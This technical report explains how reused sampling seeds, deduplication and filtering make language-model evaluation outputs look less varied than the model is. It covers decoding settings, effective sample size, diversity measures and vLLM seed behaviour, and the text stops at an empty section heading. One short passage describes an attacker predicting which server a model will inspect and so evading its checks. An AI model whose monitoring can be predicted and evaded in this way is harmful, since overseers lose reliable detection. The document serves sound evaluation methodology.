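# How reused seeds, deduplication and sample filtering narrow the behaviour a language model shows in evaluation

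## How an evaluation samples a language model

A large language model is a program that continues text. It assigns probabilities to the possible continuations of a prompt, and the software that runs it picks among them at random, so most prompts have no single fixed answer. Asking the same question a hundred times may produce anything from a flat refusal to complete instructions. An evaluation measures this behaviour. Evaluators send the model a set of prompts, collect some of its outputs, score them and report an average, such as the share of dangerous requests the model complied with.

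An evaluation's result depends on how the evaluators collect the model's outputs. If every request in a run uses the same random numbers, or a clean-up script deletes answers that look alike, the recorded outputs may be far more uniform than the model's usual behaviour. A large fall in the variety of outputs is called diversity collapse, and the term covers two situations. Training can make the model itself repetitive, so that even a fair sample of its outputs shows little variety. Or the model can remain as varied as before while the evaluation records only a narrow part of what it produces. Evaluators can tell which has happened by sampling again with different random numbers for each request and keeping every output. If the variety returns, the original collection method had removed it.

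### From probabilities to text

Language models work in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) describes how a model produces an answer one token at a time. A neural network takes the prompt and the text so far and computes the next-token distribution, which gives every possible next token a probability. A sampler draws one token from that distribution, and the software appends it to the text. This repeats until the sampler draws a special token that marks the end. One complete output is called a draw. Since each token becomes part of the input for the next, an early choice can determine the whole answer. For example, a text that opens with "I'm sorry" usually continues as a refusal.

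The network's raw output is a score z(v) for each token v. The softmax formula turns the scores into probabilities, and a setting called temperature, T, enters it as a divisor:

p(v) = exp(z(v) / T) / Σ exp(z(u) / T), where the sum runs over all tokens u.

Suppose three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0. At temperature T = 1, their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. At T = 0.5, the top token rises to 87% and the last falls below 2%; at T = 2, the top token has 51% and the last has 19%. As T approaches zero, the top token's probability approaches 100%, and as T grows without limit, the distribution approaches uniform, as *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) sets out. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, which involves no chance, so repeating a request adds nothing in principle. vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, treats a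 temperature of zero as greedy and rejects any such request that asks for more than one output.

Lowering the temperature makes improbable tokens less likely but never removes them. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* calculates that if every step has a 3% chance of producing an implausible token, a 500-token answer will almost certainly contain one, and everything after it builds on the mistake. Most systems therefore also truncate the distribution. Top-p truncation ranks the tokens by probability, keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least p (commonly 0.9 to 0.95), gives every other token a probability of zero and rescales the rest. In an example from Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters*, three tokens have probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and p is 0.5, so only the top two remain. The older top-k method keeps a fixed number of tokens instead.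 According to *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, a fixed number lets in gibberish when the distribution is sharp and cuts off reasonable options when it is flat.

### An example prompt

The worked examples from here on use one invented prompt, which asks for something the model should refuse. At the settings its users get, 90% of draws are refusals, 8% are partial answers that give some of what the prompt requests, and 2% comply in full. The behaviour rate is the probability that a draw shows a given behaviour, so the rate for full compliance on this prompt is 2%. An evaluator who takes 100 independent draws should expect two fully compliant answers, but has a 13% chance of finding none (0.98 to the power 100). With ten draws, that chance is 82%.

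Decoding settings can change these figures a lot. Suppose, for simplicity, that each kind of answer has its own opening token, that this token determines the rest of the answer, and that we start from T = 1 with no truncation. Halving the temperature squares the three probabilities before rescaling, which cuts full compliance to about 0.05%, a fortieth of what it was. At T = 1 with top-p set to 0.95, full compliance can never be sampled, because refusals and partial answers together reach 98% and the compliant opening is excluded. Under greedy decoding the model refuses every time. Real answers branch at many tokens and the effect is rarely so clean, but a behaviour rate still depends on the decoding settings as well as the model, so an evaluation run at other settings estimates a different number.

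Evaluators have a reason to lower the temperature, because doing so makes repeated runs agree. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against this unless the lower temperature is itself the object of study. In Miller's example, a model answers true/false questions, and its chance of answering correctly varies evenly between one third and one across the questions, so its average score is two thirds. At temperature zero, every chance above one half becomes one and every chance below it becomes zero, which raises the average to three quarters. The variance between questions also rises about fivefold, and repeated sampling cannot reduce it. Where the first token is the answer, Miller recommends reading its probability directly from the model, which removes the sampling noise without changing the temperature. This works for multiple-choice tests, but when the output is a page of instructions,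 an evaluator has to sample the whole page and read it.

### What the sampling seed does

Computers usually get their random numbers from a pseudorandom generator, an algorithm that expands one starting number, called the seed, into a long sequence. The sequence looks random, but the seed determines every value in it. A given generator produces the same sequence every time it starts from seed 42, and a different sequence if it starts from seed 43.

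Corvelo Benz and colleagues describe the sampler as a fixed rule that computes each token from the next-token distribution and a noise value. The model, the prompt and the noise values therefore determine the output, so two identical requests with the same sampling seed should return the same text. Requests with different prompts but the same seed use the same noise with different distributions, so their outputs can differ and still be related. This report uses "shared seed" for one sampling seed given to many requests.

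Fixing the seed does not change the model's output probabilities. Across all possible seeds, the example prompt still yields full compliance 2% of the time. Corvelo Benz and colleagues note that when several models share their noise, the sharing changes which outputs occur together but not each model's own distribution. The same reasoning applies to several prompts sent to one model. But an evaluation that uses seed 42 throughout never averages across seeds, because it reuses the same random draw for every prompt.

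From here on, "seed" alone means the sampling seed. The word has two other uses in this field. A training seed fixes random choices made while building the model, such as its initial weights or the order of its training data, and changing it produces a different model. A seed prompt is a starting text that people or programs use to write more prompts.

### The pipeline and its target

In an evaluation of this kind, evaluators first choose the prompts, often removing near-duplicates. They then draw one or more outputs for each prompt. A further draw for the same prompt under the same settings is a repeat, or an "epoch" in Inspect, the open-source evaluation framework of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Before scoring, evaluators may apply a filter, which is any rule that drops some draws, such as those that are empty, unreadable or cut off at the length limit. A scorer, which may be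 a text match, a person or another language model, then marks each remaining draw 1 if it shows the behaviour and 0 if it does not.

The last step is averaging the scores, and the order can affect the result. UK AISI's *Best Practices for Evaluations* explains that Inspect averages over the repeats of each prompt first, then over prompts. Pooling all the scores gives the same mean if every prompt keeps the same number of draws. But if a filter leaves 100 draws for one prompt and 10 for another, pooling gives the first prompt ten times the weight of the second, which may be unintended.

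The quantity that all this is meant to estimate is a weighted mean:

B = Σ w(i) b(i)

Here b(i) is the behaviour rate on prompt i, and w(i) is the weight of that prompt, with the weights adding up to 1. Equal weights are the simplest choice. Weights that follow how often users send each kind of prompt would answer a more practical question, if anyone knew the frequencies. The evaluator does not know b(i) either and puts an observed share in its place:

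estimate of B = Σ w(i) × [Σ k(i,j) y(i,j)] / [Σ k(i,j)]

Here y(i,j) is the mark for draw j on prompt i, and k(i,j) is 1 if the evaluator keeps that draw and 0 if a filter drops it. The inner sums run over draws.

Reusing seeds changes only how the marks y depend on one another. Each mark still has the right probability of being 1, so the estimate is correct on average over seeds. But the marks are positively correlated, so the estimate may be far off in any one run.

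Removing duplicate prompts changes the weights w. For example, if nine of ten equally weighted prompts are rewordings of a single request with a 2% behaviour rate, and the tenth has a rate of 30%, the mean is 4.8%. Collapsing the nine into one raises the mean to 16%, although neither the model nor any draw has changed. Which figure is better depends on what the weights should represent.

A filter affects k. Suppose it drops half of the refusals among 100 typical draws from the example prompt, perhaps because they are very short. The two compliant answers are then 2 out of 55, and the measured rate is 3.6%. If it instead drops the two compliant answers because they ran past the length limit, the measured rate is zero. Deleting duplicate outputs also affects k, because it removes draws from the count.

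None of these changes requires a change in the model. Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that an observed harm rate depends jointly on the model, how testers try to provoke the harm, the scoring rule, the threat they have in mind and the sampling protocol. Changing any of the last four changes the rate for the same model.

### What correlated draws are worth

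A run with a thousand draws may hold less information than one with fifty if the thousand draws resemble one another. Survey statisticians found this problem long ago in samples that included several people from each household, since members of a household tend to be alike. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) applies the statisticians' correction to repeated draws from one language model.

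Let N draws each have probability b of showing the behaviour, and let r be the correlation between the marks of any two of them. The variance of the number of positive marks is a sum of N variances, each b(1 − b), and N(N − 1) covariances, each r b(1 − b). Dividing by N squared gives the variance of the observed share:

b(1 − b) / N × [1 + (N − 1) r]

For independent draws the bracket equals 1. Correlation inflates the variance by the bracket, exactly as if the evaluator had made fewer draws, and that smaller number is the effective sample size:

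effective sample size = N / (1 + (N − 1) r)

With r = 0 the result is N, and every draw counts in full. With r = 1 it is N / N = 1, however many draws there are. Between these ends the effective sample size levels off at 1/r, and it does so early:

| Correlation r | 10 draws | 100 draws | 1,000 draws | Ceiling (1/r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | none |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
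| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the correlation differs from pair to pair, the formula still holds with r as the average over all pairs, so it also covers partial copying. Suppose a run on the example prompt contains ten independent draws, each recorded ten times. The average correlation is 9/99, the effective sample size is exactly 10, and the chance of finding no compliant answer among the 100 records is 82%, compared with 13% for 100 independent draws. If all 100 records are copies of one draw, that chance is 98%. In the other 2% of runs, all 100 records are compliant, so the copying exaggerates a rare behaviour instead of hiding it.

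Ordinary repeats do not have this problem. Bay and Yearick used a public log in which a small Llama model attempted each of 500 mathematics problems 256 times, in five separate sessions. They estimated the correlation between repeats of the same problem at 0.0007, so 100 repeats give about as much information as 94 independent draws. If repeats agree much more closely than the model's own probabilities imply, the pipeline is probably the cause.

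The same paper also reports correlations of 0.4 to 0.6, and the two results do not conflict. The larger figures come from pooling marks across a whole benchmark, where two attempts at one problem tend to agree because the problem is easy or hard. If the aim is to learn the average over all problems of that kind, these correlations mean that 10,000 attempts at one problem give about as much information as two independent observations. Miller also treats the questions of a test as a random sample from a larger population. In his example, where difficulty is spread evenly and marks are 0 or 1, a second answer per question cuts the variance of the average by a third, four answers cut it by half, and no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds. The remaining variance comes from the choice of questions. It is not an error for B as defined above, over a given list of prompts, but it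 becomes one when somebody reads the result as a claim about prompts that were never on the list.

Scoring can also involve repeats, when a language model rates the same output several times. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) applies the formula to such ratings. For the model it covers whose ratings are most correlated, going from ten ratings to twenty raises the effective number of ratings only from 1.116 to 1.123, so the extra ratings add almost no information.

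Effective sample size depends on the statistic being estimated. The formula is exact for an average, but the same draws can have a quite different effective sample size for other statistics. In one experiment on clustered documents, *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) found that 1,000 rows carried as much information as 217 independent observations at the median, and as much as 621 at the 95th percentile.

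## Measuring how varied a set of outputs is

Effective sample size is the number of independent draws a record is equivalent to. It doesn't measure how varied the outputs are, since a model that always refuses will produce only refusals however many independent draws are taken. Detecting a diversity collapse therefore requires a separate measure of variety, and researchers have proposed many. Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) collected 21 measures of one type alone in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, and found that researchers often give the same calculation several names or use one name for different calculations.

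"Diversity" is confusing partly because it covers three properties. Su and colleagues call them variety (how many categories are present), balance (how evenly the items are spread across them) and disparity (how different the categories are from one another). The outputs for the example prompt, with 90% refusals, 8% partial answers and 2% full compliance, have a variety of three and very poor balance. Most measures capture only one or two of these properties.

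### Comparing the texts

The simplest measures compare wording. Distinct-n is the number of different n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) in the set divided by the total number of n-grams. BLEU, a score from machine translation, measures how much a text's n-grams overlap with those of reference texts. Self-BLEU is the average BLEU score of the outputs when each is compared with all the others, so a high self-BLEU means low variety.

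Su and colleagues note that measures of this kind capture only surface variation. The refusals "I can't help with that" and "I'm unable to assist you" share no pair of consecutive words, so their distinct-2 is 100%. "I can't help with that" and "I can help with that" have six different pairs out of eight, so their distinct-2 is 75%. The opposite answers therefore count as more alike than the two refusals. Distinct-n also tends to fall as a set grows, because a larger body of text repeats more phrases, so comparisons are only fair between sets of similar size.

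Embeddings get closer to meaning. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text, such that texts with similar content get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 if they point in the same direction and near 0 if the texts have nothing in common. Averaging the distances over all pairs of n outputs gives the mean pairwise distance:

D = 2 / (n(n − 1)) × Σ (1 − cos(e(i), e(j))), where the sum runs over all pairs i < j.

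Mean pairwise distance, D, is the most common embedding measure, but it is not a very good one. Su and colleagues built sets of 10,000 items from simulated points and Wikipedia texts, changing the number of categories, their balance or their disparity while holding the other two fixed. Several alternatives beat mean pairwise distance on all three properties. The best overall was graph entropy, which they compute on a network built from the embeddings. D can change little even when the number of categories grows a lot. If outputs have distance 0 within a category and 1 between categories, and the k categories are equally common, D is about 1 − 1/k in a large set, which gives 0.5 for two categories, 0.9 for ten and only 0.98 for fifty.

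A similarity score also has to be compared with a baseline. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argued that language models repeat themselves and one another on open-ended prompts, partly because many pairs of responses to the same prompt had a similarity above 0.8. Its baseline was responses to different prompts, which have a median similarity of about 0.11. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, used a stricter baseline of responses that express different ideas but answer the same prompt. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Much of the apparent repetition therefore came from answering the same question, but not all of it, since the original pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often. In the same way, a refusal and a compliant answer are likely to score as similar if both discuss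 the request at length.

The Vendi Score turns similarities into a count. As *The Vendi Score* (2022) defines it, one first fills an n × n table K with the similarity of every pair of outputs, where each output has similarity 1 with itself. Dividing K by n gives a matrix whose eigenvalues add up to 1, so one can treat them as probabilities λ(i) and take the exponential of their entropy:

Vendi Score = exp(−Σ λ(i) ln λ(i))

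The Vendi Score is 1 if all outputs are identical and n if no two are at all similar. For two outputs with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2, so a pair with a similarity of 0.8 counts as about 1.4 outputs. The method needs no categories, but any fault in the similarity function affects the score. If all answers to one prompt are rated similar because they share a topic, the score will be low even if the answers differ in other ways.

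### Counting behaviours

Safety evaluators usually care what an answer does, so sorting the outputs into behaviours and counting those often makes more sense. A person, a language model or a clustering algorithm can do the sorting. The simplest measure is the number of distinct behaviours, which ignores how common each one is and depends heavily on how fine the categories are. For example, Schaeffer and colleagues collected 50 metaphors from each of 15 models on each of twelve topics. One clustering algorithm found 22 to 41 clusters per topic, another 6 to 17 and a third 4 to 23.

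The effective number of behaviours takes frequency into account. If p(i) is the share of draws that show behaviour i, then

effective number = exp(−Σ p(i) ln p(i))

An effective number of 3 means the set is as varied as one with three equally common behaviours. It differs from the effective sample size, which counts draws. Ecologists have long used the same formula to count species, and the Vendi Score applies it to eigenvalues instead of the shares of behaviours.

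The effective number for the example prompt is about 1.5. This is of little use for judging safety by itself, because the formula doesn't take into account which behaviour has which probability. A model that complied 90% of the time and refused 2% of the time would get the same score. Small samples tend to make the effective number too low. For the example prompt, the most likely result of ten draws is ten refusals, which has a probability of 35% and gives an effective number of 1.

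Schaeffer and colleagues show that measured variety depends heavily on what one counts. *Artificial Hivemind* had reported that 25 models, asked 50 times each for a metaphor involving time, produced just two main clusters, time as a river and time as a weaver. In the replication, a language model labelled what each of 750 responses compared time to. "River" appeared in 80.5% of them, and the effective number of comparisons was 6.23. But 132 responses listed several metaphors, and among the 617 that gave only one, the effective number was 1.86. Although 1.86 is close to two, "river" held 85.1% of those responses and the rest were scattered over many small groups. An effective number near 2 can mean two equally common behaviours or one dominant behaviour with a long tail, so the largest share is worth reporting too.

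Evaluators also choose how much weight to give rare behaviours. Ecologists use a family of such counts, called Hill numbers. Order 0 is the number of categories, order 1 is the exponential of entropy, and order 2 is 1 / Σ p(i)², which gives rare categories less weight. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the Vendi Score to the whole family. The results can differ a lot. For a collection of 73 websites, *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026) reports an effective number of designs of 12.0 (95% confidence interval 9.1 to 15.0) with the order-2 Vendi Score. Sorting the same sites into design types gives 6.0 at order 2 and 8.0 at order 1.

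All these measures describe the outputs that an evaluator has. The Good-Turing estimate is about the ones still missing. It estimates the total probability of all behaviours that have not yet appeared:

unseen probability ≈ (number of behaviours seen exactly once) / (number of draws)

If we remove one draw from the set, its behaviour is missing from the remaining draws only when it was seen exactly once. The share of draws whose behaviour was seen once therefore estimates how often the next draw will show a new behaviour. More precisely, a behaviour with probability p appears exactly once in N independent draws with probability N p(1 − p)^(N − 1). Dividing by N and summing over behaviours gives Σ p(1 − p)^(N − 1), which is the average total probability of the behaviours still unseen after N − 1 draws.

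The estimate is noisy when there are few behaviours. A run of 100 draws on the example prompt might contain 91 refusals, nine partial answers and no full compliance. The estimate would then be zero because no behaviour appears exactly once, even though the model has a 2% chance of complying fully. Like the effective number, the estimate does not measure how harmful the missing behaviour might be.

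### Ten draws in three versions

Suppose ten independent draws on another prompt give seven refusals, two partial answers and one fully compliant answer. There are three behaviours, the effective number is exp(0.80), or about 2.2, and the unseen estimate is 1/10.

We can make two altered copies of the record. The first contains every draw ten times, as may happen when a pipeline reuses a seed. The second keeps only one draw per cluster, as after aggressive deduplication. To calculate mean pairwise distance, we assume a distance of 0 within a cluster and 1 between clusters.

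| Measure | Original ten draws | Every draw copied ten times | One draw kept per cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | 10 | 100 | 3 |
| Number of behaviours | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Effective number | 2.2 | 2.2 | 3 |
| Unseen estimate | 10% | 0% | 100% |
| Mean pairwise distance | 0.51 | 0.46 | 1 |
| Share of full compliance | 10% | 10% | 33% |

The copied record still has an effective sample size of 10, but an evaluator can't tell this from the number of behaviours or the effective number, and may trust both as if they came from 100 independent draws. The unseen estimate is the most misleading. It falls to zero because removing any one output leaves nine copies of it, so its behaviour is never new to the rest. The evaluator may then conclude that the run found every behaviour, although it found only those that appeared in ten draws.

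The wording measures show the opposite effect. Distinct-n drops to a tenth of its value and self-BLEU rises to its maximum of 1, because every output now has an exact copy among the references. This looks like a collapse of the model, although the copied set contains every text in the original. The Vendi Score does not change if every output has the same number of copies. Uneven copying tends to lower it, so *One Tool, One Taste?* does not use resampling with replacement to compute error bars, since that would repeat some items at random.

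Keeping one draw per cluster misleads in a different way, by treating the three behaviours as equally common. This raises the effective number to 3 and more than triples the share of full compliance. The unseen estimate of 100% implies that the next draw is certain to show a new behaviour, which is clearly wrong when seven of the ten original draws were refusals. The three texts show which behaviours appeared in this run but not how often each one did, so any measure that uses frequencies is meaningless when computed from them.

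### Variety lost in the model

A set of outputs may be narrow even without reused seeds, deduplication or filtering, because the models' own behaviour is often narrow. In *Sampling More, Getting Less*, Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to name a random city in the world, and the great majority of its answers were Valparaíso, Chile. They looked for the cause in the next-token distributions of 14 other language models. For a prompt with a set V of valid answers, they define validity as the total probability the model gives to V, and diversity as the effective number of valid answers divided by the size of V. A model that named only four of the 50 US states, each equally often, would have a validity of 100% and a diversity of 8%.

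They describe two faults that force a choice between validity and diversity. Under poor order calibration, the model ranks some invalid tokens above valid ones, so no cut-off such as top-k or top-p can keep all the valid tokens without letting in invalid ones. Under poor shape calibration, the ranking may be right, but a few valid tokens hold nearly all the probability and the rest sit in a long tail. Raising the temperature then makes the valid tokens in the tail more likely, but it also raises the probability of a great many invalid ones.

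These losses multiply over the length of an answer. Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove a bound for an idealised model in which every valid token ranks above every invalid one and probabilities fall by a constant factor from one rank to the next. As the required validity approaches 100%, the highest possible diversity approaches 2^(−m), where m is the number of positions at which the answer could validly continue in more than one way. With ten such positions, this limit is less than 0.1%. Real distributions do not follow this pattern exactly, so the bound is more useful for explaining why diversity might collapse than for predicting how far.

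To measure how much diversity is lost when a model ranks invalid tokens above valid ones, the researchers tried every candidate token at the first two steps of an answer, let the model complete each text and had another model judge the result. At those two steps, they then sampled only from the tokens that had led to valid answers, and left the rest of the generation unchanged. The mean pairwise distance of the outputs was 0.40, compared with 0.33 for the best setting of top-k and 0.25 for both top-p and plain temperature sampling. The standard deviations are 0.11 to 0.15, so the gaps are only suggestive. In a simpler test, a Llama model had to name a random US state. Keeping exactly as many top tokens as there were valid ones gave full validity and full diversity, so the ordering was fine there and the problem was the shape of the distribution.

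Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, tested whether models can imitate a random draw on request. For example, they asked for a digit from 0 to 9 with equal probability, or a number from a normal distribution. They repeated each request in 1,024 independent calls. For two Qwen and two Gemini models, every statistical test rejected the hypothesis that the answers followed the requested distribution, with p-values no larger than about 10^(−42). Changing the temperature, top-p or top-k did not fix this.

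These errors were large, which the p-values alone don't show, because with a thousand draws even a modest error can produce a tiny p-value. In one task the model had to choose which of four servers to inspect, giving each the same chance so that an attacker could not predict the choice. An attacker who knows the model's habits picks the server it inspects least. If the choice were perfectly random, the attacker would succeed 75% of the time. Against three Gemini models, the success rate was between 96.6% and 99.9%, so each model had at least one server that it almost never inspected.

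Training after the initial text-prediction stage seems to make this worse. Gu and colleagues read the probabilities for a random digit directly from the models. The reasoning version of OLMo 3 7B put 69% on a single digit, while the base version gave each digit between 5.7% and 13.6%. Size and skill do not help either. In *Gacha Decoding*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared five Qwen 3.5 models and found that those better at following instructions tended to give less varied responses to open-ended chat prompts. Schaeffer and colleagues, who criticise *Artificial Hivemind*, do not dispute the concentration. Of the original responses they re-examined, 90.2% compared time to a river.

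A model that names Valparaíso nearly every time will do the same for users, so the behaviour rate b(i) should reflect that repetition, and an evaluation should not treat it as an error to correct.

### Methods that recover variety

Models can still produce much of the missing variety. Gu and colleagues found that larger models can quite reliably turn a random number in the prompt into a sample from the requested distribution, which suggests that they can follow the procedure but lack a source of randomness.

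In *String Seed of Thought*, Misaki and Akiba (2025) prompt the model to write a random string and then compute its choice from that string. A common method is to add up the character codes and take the remainder after dividing by the number of options. This works even if the characters are not very random, because the biases shrink with every character added. Suppose there are three options and the characters are drawn independently, each with a total variation distance of 0.25 from uniform (the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event). By their bound, ten characters then bring the final choice to within 0.1% of uniform.

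They tested five models on coin flips and similar choices, in ten rounds of 100 trials. When the prompt asked for heads 30% of the time and tails 70%, GPT-4o's divergence from the target was 0.117 in every round, the value that results from always answering tails. The random string cut this to 0.010. With DeepSeek-R1, the divergence fell from 0.070 to 0.0015, about the same as an ordinary random number generator (0.0019). The method also helped with open-ended questions. Out of eight responses per question, DeepSeek-R1 gave an average of 6.19 distinct ones with the method, 4.70 without it, and 5.57 when the temperature was raised to 1 instead. Models with fewer than about 8 billion parameters often fail at the arithmetic the method requires.

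Putting an unrelated word before the prompt has a smaller effect. Agrawal and Goyal (2026), in *Addressing LLM Diversity by Infusing Random Concepts*, asked four models for lists of ten items, with 100 prompts and 100 queries each. On prompts such as "Name 10 Olympic sports", a random word raised the median number of different items from 18 to 35 for Gemma 3 4B, but only from 16 to 18 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Most of Gemma's new items were rare, so its effective number of items rose less, from about 14 to about 18. These figures come from its average entropy, which rose from 3.85 to 4.16, and assume the unit is bits because no other unit fits the counts.

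Gacha Decoding moves the random choice outside the model. The model first lists the decisions that will shape its response, such as the setting and main character of a story. For each decision, the model writes several options and an external random number generator picks one. The model takes that choice into account when it lists the next options, then writes a response that follows all the choices. Geng and colleagues count only responses whose quality is above 95% of the average for ordinary sampling, so that gibberish cannot inflate the score. On open-ended chat, with 256 responses per prompt from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, the method's Vendi Score was 7.1 times that of ordinary sampling.

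In ablations with 128 responses per prompt, the full method scored 10.6. When the model chose from its own list without the external generator, the score fell to 5.3 because it kept choosing options near the middle. On GPT-OSS-120B, raising the temperature to 3 and sampling from the top 20 tokens lifted the chat score only from 2.4 to 3.5. It also cut the creative writing score from 5.3 to 0.4, because few stories were still good enough to count. Gacha Decoding stays diverse even under greedy decoding.

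These methods can help an evaluator look for behaviours that ordinary sampling would take thousands of draws to find. But they change the prompt or the way the system chooses its answer, so a rate measured with them applies to the changed system. If Gacha Decoding gives the model three options, "refuse", "answer in part" and "comply", and picks one at random, a third of the responses will comply fully even if the model complies with only 2% of ordinary requests.

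### Separating a narrow model from a narrow record

Some of the narrowness that Gu and colleagues recorded came from outside the models. In one experiment, they let Gemini models write and run Python code to draw random numbers. The code was usually correct and set no seed, but it drew the same numbers on every run. They suggest that the environment running the code probably started from a fixed seed each time. When the prompt told the models to seed the generator with the current time, those that reliably did so produced good random draws. The number of behaviours and the effective number are both calculated only from the recorded outputs, so neither could have been used to distinguish this fault from a model's tendency to pick one digit.

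The fresh sampling described at the start of the report can distinguish them if only the way outputs are collected changes. The evaluator keeps the model version, prompts, temperature and truncation settings the same, gives every request its own seed, turns off any cache that would return stored answers, and records every output, including duplicate, empty and truncated ones. The evaluator then sorts the old and new outputs together into the same categories of behaviour and compares equal numbers of records, because larger samples tend to contain more behaviours.

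Suppose the original record for the example prompt is 100 refusals. If 100 fresh draws include partial and compliant answers and have an effective number near 1.5, the original pipeline hid that variety. If the fresh draws are also 100 refusals, the model itself is narrow at these settings, because a model that refuses 90% of the time would produce such a run only about 0.003% of the time. Both causes can also be present. The fresh draws may be more varied than the original record but still far less varied than the prompt allows. The difference in variety between the two sets is then the part that the pipeline removed.

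The evaluator can find which step narrows the outputs by restoring the steps one at a time. Testing deduplication or a filter takes no new sampling, because the evaluator can apply it to the fresh draws and recompute the measures. Reused seeds and caches affect the sampling itself, so testing each one requires another run.

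## Repeated runs that return the same draw

A repeat adds information only if the sampler uses new random numbers for it. Otherwise a hundred repeats of the example prompt all return the same draw, and the evaluator gets no error message.

Greedy decoding is the simplest case because it uses no random numbers. An evaluator who sends the example prompt a hundred times with greedy decoding gets a hundred refusals and is certain to miss full compliance. With a hundred copies of one random draw, the evaluator would miss it 98% of the time.

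At higher temperatures the result depends on the seed, and programs that run language models handle seeds in different ways.

### Request seeds and engine seeds in vLLM

*Break Step* (Liu and Han, 2026) describes how vLLM picks a token. For every token v in the vocabulary, vLLM draws a random number q(v) from an exponential distribution with mean 1, then picks the token with the largest ratio p(v)/q(v). If we think of q(v)/p(v) as the arrival time of token v, vLLM picks the token that arrives first. These times are exponential with rate p(v), and a token's chance of arriving first is proportional to its rate. Since the rates add up to 1, vLLM picks each token with probability exactly p(v).

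If a request includes its own seed, vLLM gives it a separate random generator that starts from that seed. The numbers q(v) then depend only on the seed, the step and the token's position in the vocabulary, so identical requests with the same seed get the same token at every step.

An evaluator can easily give many requests the same seed by mistake, because vLLM's generate function applies one settings object to every prompt in a list. If the object contains seed 42 and the evaluator lists the example prompt 100 times, all 100 requests get seed 42. vLLM changes the seed only between the parallel samples of a single request, and the parameter n sets how many samples there are. With n = 1, the 100 requests therefore return the same draw 100 times, while a single request with n = 100 would return 100 different draws.

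The engine seed is a separate setting for the whole program. Requests without their own seed get their random numbers from one batched call. Liu and Han note that the rows of this call are independent, so a hundred unseeded repeats within one run are a hundred independent draws. But each time the program restarts, it begins from the same random state, and results stay consistent between runs even at temperatures above zero. According to vLLM's *Reproducibility* documentation page, the engine seed defaults to 0 in V1, the newer version of the engine, and users can't leave it unset because some features, such as speculative decoding (a way to speed up generation), need several worker processes to sample the same outputs.

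If an evaluator runs a script five times, with 20 unseeded repeats of the example prompt each time, the pooled results have 100 outputs but may contain only 20 independent draws. With 20 draws, the chance of finding no fully compliant answer is 67%, compared with 13% for 100 independent draws. The evaluator may also take the agreement between the five runs as a sign that the result is robust.

The runs do not always repeat exactly. vLLM does not guarantee reproducibility by default, partly because its scheduling can vary between runs. If requests enter the batch in a different order, the random numbers go to different requests. A server left running between evaluations also keeps advancing its random number generator. The pooled record therefore holds somewhere between 20 and 100 draws' worth of information, and the exact amount cannot be determined from the settings alone. Giving each run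 its own engine seed avoids the problem.

The same fault can occur when several copies of an engine run side by side. Liu and Han cite a bug report from UniRL, a codebase for reinforcement learning, in which engine replicas share one stream of random numbers. An evaluator who splits 100 repeats evenly between four such replicas could get only 25 distinct draws, each four times.

### An audit of a published script

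*Collapse or Thrive* (Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) is a peer-reviewed study of models trained on their own outputs. In each call, its sampling script sends vLLM 64 identical empty prompts and requests 64 samples of each, all under one seed. Liu and Han ran this call with a small Qwen model as a stand-in. They replaced the empty prompt with a single special token because vLLM 0.5.4, the version the script specifies, rejects an empty prompt for that model. They also tried a newer version of vLLM and some other prompts. Every call returned 4,096 outputs, and the table shows how many distinct texts were among them.

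| Prompts in the call | vLLM 0.5.4 | vLLM 0.10.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 64 copies of the one-token prompt, one seed | 64 | 166 |
| 64 copies of "The", one seed | 64 | 68 |
| 64 different prompts, one seed | 4,080 | 4,085 |
| 64 different prompts, no seed | 4,085 | 4,084 |

Each request drew 64 samples with different seeds, but every request used the same 64 seeds. Under version 0.5.4, all requests returned the same 64 texts in the same order. There was no unseeded run with identical prompts to measure how often this model repeats a text, but such a match is very unlikely to be chance.

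These 4,096 outputs therefore have an effective sample size of 64. An evaluator should expect about 82 fully compliant answers in 4,096 independent draws from the example prompt, but has a 27% chance of finding none in 64 draws.

Version 0.10.2 returns 102 extra texts for the one-token prompt, but these are not new draws, because the seeds still repeat across requests. Of the pairs that should match, 95% are identical, and the rest diverge late because of rounding errors. An evaluator who counted distinct texts would overestimate the number of draws by a factor of 2.6.

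Liu and Han also looked for this pattern in the data that Kazdan and colleagues released. One dataset, from the second round of training of Google's Gemma-2-27B, has 12,531 rows but only 907 distinct texts. Of the distinct texts, 167 occur between 54 and 60 times each, close to the 64 copies that one call would write, and together they make up three quarters of the rows. But other texts occur four times, or 27 or 28 times, and the shared seed does not explain those counts. Liu and Han acknowledge that they cannot separate copies caused by the seed from texts the model would have repeated under any seed, and they do not say how much the repetition affected the study's results.

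This script generates training data, but an evaluation would make the same kind of call if it listed a prompt many times under one seeded configuration.

### SGLang's deterministic mode

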